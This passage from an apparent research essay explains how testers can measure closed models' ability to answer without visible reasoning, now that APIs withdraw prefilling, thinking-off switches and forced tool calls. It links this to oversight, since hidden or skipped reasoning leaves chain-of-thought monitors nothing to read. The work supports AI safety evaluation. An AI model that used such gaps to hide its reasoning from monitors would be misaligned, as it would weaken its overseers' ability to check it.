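Testers are also losing control of temperature. Anthropic's API rejects any temperature other than the default on Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and every later model in the table. From API version 2026-10-21, it rejects the temperature parameter on all models, so running Opus 4.5 at temperature zero requires an earlier API version. The setting affects scores because a model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 is right every time at temperature zero but only about 60 per cent of the time at the default. To compare old and new models fairly, testers need to run both at the default temperature, several times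 per question.

### How the controls disappeared

Claude models lost support for prefilling first, starting with Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, and no Claude model since has supported it. The option to turn thinking off was removed more gradually. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched on 9 June with thinking permanently on. Opus 5, launched on 24 July, allows thinking to be turned off only at high effort or below, and Opus 5.5, launched sixty days later, doesn't allow it at all.

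For twelve weeks, testers could use forced tool calls on the newest Fable model. That ended on 1 September, when Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rejected them. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 also rejected them later that month, but Fable 5 still accepts them.

A plain instruction not to think may also have become less effective. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* reports that Fable 5.1 usually follows a line such as "answer directly without deliberating". In Anthropic's tests, a similar line did not stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above. Anthropic gives no rates for either model, so the size of the change is unclear.

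Haiku 5.5 is an exception to this trend. It came out two weeks after Opus 5.5 and accepts both disabled thinking and forced calls. Anthropic describes it as a model for high-volume and latency-sensitive work. OpenAI likewise recommends "none" for tasks where speed is critical and reasoning doesn't help, such as voice and classification. Both companies seem to keep the option to disable reasoning where customers pay for speed, but neither states this as its policy.

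### The reasons providers give

Anthropic ended forced tool calls because, according to its *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1*, thinking is always on for this model and a forced call would skip it. The model would then write its working into the tool's arguments, which makes them worse.

This explanation is useful for testing Fable 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, which accept forced tool calls but don't allow hidden reasoning to be turned off. It supports the inference that a forced call makes such a model skip its hidden reasoning. It also confirms that the tool needs a narrow answer field, since the reasoning is likely to reappear in any free text. Anthropic's remark about quality suggests that the format itself may lower the score, so a result from a forced call could well underestimate what the model can do.

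No comparable explanation is available for restricting the off switch. OpenAI lists the restriction without explaining it. Anthropic argues in general terms that a model answering in a single pass has to get everything right without a chance to check its work. That is a reason to have thinking on by default, but not to forbid customers from turning it off. The release note on Opus 4.6 doesn't explain why prefilling ended either.

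Distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's output, would be a poor explanation for an API's refusal to turn thinking off, because a reply produced with thinking off contains no hidden reasoning to steal. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes campaigns that use thousands of fake accounts to extract Claude's reasoning, and gives this as the reason for new restrictions on editing a conversation around its thinking blocks, but Anthropic doesn't connect these restrictions with the off switch. Distillation might better explain a refusal to allow prefilling, since a carefully chosen opening could perhaps get a model to write out its reasoning in the visible reply, but this is conjecture.

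The measures against distillation do affect one part of the test, the run that measures how well the model does with reasoning. On six recent Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, the API may refuse a request that tries to get the model's internal reasoning into the reply. Refusals may lower the score, so a tester should leave thinking on for that run and not ask for visible steps.

### Whether a clean test is impossible

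On a strict view, no outsider can verify that a closed model answered without hidden reasoning. The provider writes the chat template, runs the model, counts the tokens and encrypts the reasoning, so all direct evidence about hidden reasoning comes from the company whose product is being tested. Even if the API has a setting that turns reasoning off, testers have to trust the company that it works.

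If a tester changes the thinking mode between a tool call and its result, Anthropic's API runs the request with thinking disabled and returns no error. This wouldn't harm an immediate-answer test, but it means that a successful request doesn't prove the requested mode was in effect.

The strict view is right that a tester can't be certain hidden reasoning was suppressed. But requiring certainty would rule out nearly every measurement of a closed model, since an outsider can't verify which version of the model answered either. Most uses of a score require only that the error be small, and a tester can often show that it probably is.

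Suppose a model with an off switch scores 40 per cent on 1,000 questions. Every reply matches the strict answer format, has no thinking block and comes with a reasoning count of zero. The tester also mixes in 300 long control questions, and the model gets them all wrong. If hidden reasoning is as common on the test questions as on the controls, the model did long hidden reasoning in at most about 1 per cent of trials. Even if that reasoning corrected a wrong answer every time, it added at most about 1 point to the score.

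Short hidden steps are harder to exclude, because they wouldn't help the model on the long controls. To add 5 points, they would have to turn at least 50 of the 1,000 answers from wrong to right. In each of those trials, the provider would also have to return no thinking block and report no reasoning tokens. That would take a systematic fault or deliberate misreporting, not just an occasional counting error.

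I think the test is still possible in such a case, because the report can state the assumptions behind the remaining error and let readers judge them. A second control makes the result more convincing if it would fail in a different way from the first. On Haiku 5.5, for example, a tester can disable thinking in one run and force a tool call in another. Similar scores would make it less likely that either control is failing badly, though a leak in one run could still cancel out a format effect in the other.

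The tester has no documented way to request the strict condition on Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and 5.2, Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, or the four GPT-6 models that reject "none". Some Claude replies may still meet it, because Claude's "always on" thinking is adaptive and the model can skip it on a simple request. But the tester can only observe which questions the model answers immediately, not control them.

Immediate answers matter for safety even when the API doesn't let customers request them. The model may still answer without reasoning first, and a monitor then has no chain of thought to read.

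### Keeping the trials without reasoning

If a model has no control for suppressing reasoning, a tester can set the lowest effort level, ask for only the answer and keep the replies where the API reports no reasoning. On Fable 5.2 this means low effort, because Anthropic's finding about instructions applies at medium effort and above. A pilot run will show whether any replies qualify.

A small token cap makes this cheaper on Claude because it cuts off a reply that starts with long thinking after a few tokens. A little thinking could still fit under the cap, so the tester has to check the reasoning count of every answer.

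The kept replies are a biased sample because they come mainly from questions that the model treats as simple. The invented results below, for 200 sums at each level of difficulty, illustrate this bias. The lower bound counts every discarded trial as wrong, and the upper bound counts every one as right.

| Operations per sum | Replies without reasoning | Right among these | Accuracy of kept replies | Bounds on silent accuracy |
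|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 196 | 192 | 98% | 96–98% |
| 4 | 120 | 96 | 80% | 48–88% |
| 6 | 10 | 6 | 60% | 3–98% |

The method gives a precise result for two operations, where there was little doubt to begin with, but almost no information for six. This is easy to miss because 60 per cent accuracy on the kept replies looks respectable, even though it is based on ten answers.

The lower bounds can still be useful. For example, 96 right answers out of 200 are enough to refute the claim that a model can't do four-operation sums without writing anything down, provided that the reasoning counts are correct and guessing can't explain the result. But a safety case requires an upper limit on what the model can do without writing anything down, and this method can't provide one for harder questions.

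If the tester has opted in to automatic fallback, Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 may answer requests that Fable 5.2's safety classifiers decline. Benchmarks on dangerous skills are the most likely to trigger this, so the tester should leave fallback off and count a refusal as a failed trial.

### Older models

A tester can also study an earlier model that still accepts the controls. Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 accept all three, while Sonnet 5 accepts disabled thinking and forced calls. The data is much cleaner, but it describes a model that its developer has since replaced. A low score for Opus 4.5 doesn't show that Opus 5.5 would also score low, because Opus 5.5 may do more work in each forward pass.

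Old models also become unavailable. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) announced on 30 September that Sonnet 4.5 would retire on 30 November. Anthropic also retired Opus 4.1 and the first Claude 4 models about two months after announcing their retirement, and requests to them then returned an error. Anthropic lists Sonnet 5 as a legacy model that will stay available until at least 30 June 2027.

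Anthropic lets researchers apply for continued access to several retired models, including Opus 4.1, but a tester can't count on getting it. It is safer to test each model soon after release, under every control it accepts, and to keep the raw replies and usage records. Researchers can then score the old replies by a new rule, even if nobody can run the model again.

### Open-weight models

A tester who has downloaded an open-weight model can close the thinking block, prefill the answer and inspect every token, and no provider can withdraw these controls later. Open-weight models are therefore the best models for developing a test and finding out how each control affects the score.

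Results from open-weight models don't transfer reliably to closed models. In Baherwani and colleagues' tests, for example, filler before the answer helped Opus 4.5 but not Qwen3-235B. If two models differ that much in how they use extra forward passes, one is a poor stand-in for the other. An open-weight model may also be less capable than the closed model the tester wants to know about.

Open-weight models can still help calibrate the weaker methods. A tester could run one with its thinking block closed, then run it again with thinking allowed and keep only the replies it gave without thinking. The gap between the two scores gives a rough estimate of how much selection distorts the second method. This comparison requires a model that skips thinking on some questions even when thinking is allowed, as models trained with methods like *AdaptThink* do.

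### Tests by developers or outside evaluators

The developer of a closed model can change the template, force an answer after an empty thinking block and read the raw tokens, just as a tester can with an open-weight model. When the API rejects every control, testing by the developer is probably the only way to get a reliable upper limit on what the model can do without writing out its reasoning.

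A test run by the developer isn't independent. The developer has an interest in the result, particularly if a safety case depends on it, and outsiders can't repeat the run. Publishing the prompts, leak rates and discarded trials would help, but readers would still have to trust the developer about the hidden channel. Evaluators from another organisation could solve much of this problem if the developer let them run the test themselves and inspect the raw output.

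Evaluators need a working off switch for reasoning and the complete token sequence of each reply, including the markers around the thinking block. Permission to use a restricted model is not enough, because Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it has verified, yet the model rejects the same controls for them as Fable 5.2 does for everyone else.

Fear of distillation is a weak reason for a developer to refuse evaluators these controls. When the controls suppress the reasoning, the output contains none to copy. Failed trials might reveal some, but the developer could supervise the evaluators or let them work on its own machines.

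Even with complete access, the evaluators would need solved examples and very easy questions to tell whether a model failed because it lacked the ability or because the format was unfamiliar.

### A trend line without the newest models

Ward and colleagues' trend ends with GPT-5.5, at about three minutes and a doubling time of 373 days (interval 167 to 691). If nobody can add later models, estimates for them have to come from extending the line. One year after GPT-5.5, the central estimate is

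3 × 2^(365/373) ≈ 5.9 minutes,

and the two ends of the interval give 4.3 and 13.6 minutes. After two years, the range is about 6 to 62 minutes. These figures also assume that progress continues at the same rate, which is exactly what a new measurement would test.

A bigger danger is that the trend line continues with smaller models, because these may still allow reasoning to be turned off when the same companies' newest flagships don't. Suppose the time horizon of a company's largest model doubles from 3 to 6 minutes in a year, and that of its smaller model doubles from 2 to 4. If the new largest model doesn't accept the controls, the best measurable horizon rises only from 3 to 4 minutes, and the doubling time appears to be 2.4 years instead of one. A reader might conclude that silent reasoning is levelling off because researchers can no longer test it in the largest model.

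Comparing models of the same class avoids this. Every Claude Sonnet model from 4.5 to 5.5 lets a tester turn thinking off, so someone who collected data on Sonnet 4.5 before its retirement can build a consistent series with the same prompt and answer format. The Opus series loses this consistency at 5.5. The Sonnet results can't establish the horizon of Opus 5.5, but they can show whether the ability to answer without thinking is still growing in at least one family of models.

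Adding the flagships by a weaker method would cause the opposite problem. If a chart scores Opus 5 with thinking off and Opus 5.5 only on its kept replies, the second score may be higher just because the hard questions were dropped. The tester can estimate this effect by running Opus 5 both ways. If it scores 40 per cent with thinking off and 60 per cent on the kept replies, a 20-point rise from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 would be no evidence of progress. The correction might differ for Opus 5.5, which may skip thinking on a different set of questions.

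The chart should therefore mark each change of method and show a range for any model whose hidden reasoning the tester couldn't control. For Opus 5.5, the range might run from 30 to 90 per cent. That is too wide to extend the trend, but it lets readers see that the newest point is missing, which they would have to guess if the line simply stopped at Opus 5.
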